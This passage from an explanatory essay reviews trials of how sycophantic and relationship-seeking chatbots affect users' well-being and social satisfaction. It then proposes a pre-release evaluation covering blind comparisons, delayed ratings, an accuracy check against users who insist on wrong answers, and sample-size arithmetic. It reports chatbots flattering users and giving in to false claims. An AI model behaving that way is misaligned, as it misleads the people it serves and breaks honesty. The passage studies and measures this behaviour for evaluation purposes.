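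The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Participants who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who talked about politics. The trial can't show whether humour or warmth alone would have these effects, because the team changed several traits at once.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 Americans either discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than people with the neutral chatbot (an average of 5.51 out of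 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent about as much time with others. The team had planned the satisfaction comparison as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users felt less understood as the month went on, and the decline was faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk's team varied companionable behaviour while the other team varied agreement, which may explain why their results differ. People may tire of a chatbot's personality sooner than they tire of hearing that they are right. If so, repeating the same rating after three weeks would reveal a tiresome personality but not flattery.

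Evidence from longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who dropped out, but participants had chosen to use the service themselves, so growing loneliness could have led to both the use and the lower well-being.

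### Taking people at their word

A user might reasonably object that they asked for comfort, received it and said they liked it, and now a developer proposes to withhold it because a survey measured something else. Han and colleagues make a related point about paid annotators, whose judgements follow guidelines that researchers wrote and may not match what ordinary users want. People also enjoy jokes and sympathy for their own sake, and a joke can be worth telling even if it doesn't improve anyone's health.

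Some people who prefer a sycophantic chatbot seem to know what they are choosing. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objective advice. Overriding the first group's choice would be paternalistic, and the measured drop in their social satisfaction was only a fifth of a point.

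The objection is weaker when people can't tell that a reply is flattering them, because they haven't agreed to the trade. It also doesn't justify training the default model on everyone's clicks, which would give a user who wants frankness the style that other people's clicks rewarded. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users and promised them more control over the model's personality.

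Asking the same user again a week later is much less paternalistic than replacing their judgement with an expert's. If they still endorse the comforting reply, that should count heavily in its favour. A developer can let people choose a gentle or playful style on the same terms, but the model should still deliver bad news in whichever style they choose.

### A test before release

A developer can compare the new model with the current one in conversations that users have started for their own reasons. The company xAI did this for two weeks in November 2025, when it ran blind comparisons on live traffic and found that users preferred Grok 4.1 to its predecessor 64.78% of the time. That measures immediate preference, so a fuller test needs several parts:

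1. **Blind comparison.** At a random point in a conversation, the user sees one reply from each model, in random order and without names. They can pick one, both or neither.
2. **Longer use.** Other users talk to only one of the models for four weeks, chosen at random, because stale jokes and growing attachment don't show up in a single pair.
3. **Delayed ratings.** A week later, and again after four weeks, users reread a conversation and say whether they would want such replies again and how any advice turned out.
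4. **Accuracy.** Both models answer questions with known answers, then face a user who insists on a wrong one. Some of these users should sound upset, since researchers still dispute whether training for warmth makes models less reliable.

The delayed survey must include people who have stopped using the model. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users endorse its replies and 400 don't. If half of the dissatisfied users leave and never answer, measured approval will be 75% instead of 60%.

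Users can also fill in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire with separate scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In its validation, deliberately sycophantic chatbots scored far higher on the first two but only moderately higher on excitement, so the scale can help distinguish a lively model from a sycophantic one. It can't replace the accuracy check, because users may not notice the flattery.

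#### How many people

Suppose the new model's true win rate is 55%. By the usual standards, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting this (its power), and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. Those standards supply the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{(0.55-0.50)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.25}{0.0025} = 784$$

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
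|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |

The 108 direct comparisons in *HAL*'s human test could reliably detect only a win rate of about 63%.

If a fifth of users answer "both" or "neither", the developer needs 980 comparisons to get 784 with a winner. Repeated comparisons from one person also provide less information than the same number from different people. If each user makes ten, and their answers have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, from 784 to about 1,490. To get delayed ratings from 784 people at the 37% response rate of *Living with AI Companions*, the developer would have to start with about 2,100.

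Results by user group need even larger samples. People who want emotional support may dislike a model that people who want quick answers enjoy, and an overall win rate of 55% could hide this. Detecting a 55% win rate takes 784 comparisons in each group, and detecting a 5-point difference between two groups' win rates takes about 1,570 in each. The developer should name the groups in advance, because testing ten groups at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when no real differences exist.

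Effects on well-being are harder to detect. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found for social satisfaction, requires 392 people per model. Detecting a difference of 0.06 requires about 4,360. A small company may have to rely on published trials for evidence about well-being.

The developer should also decide beforehand what to do if the measures conflict. A model that wins the blind comparison but gives in to false claims more often shouldn't ship. If users prefer the new model at first but not a week later, the developer could offer it as an optional style and keep the current model as the default. If the new model wins overall but loses among people who came for emotional support, the developer can keep the current model for those conversations.
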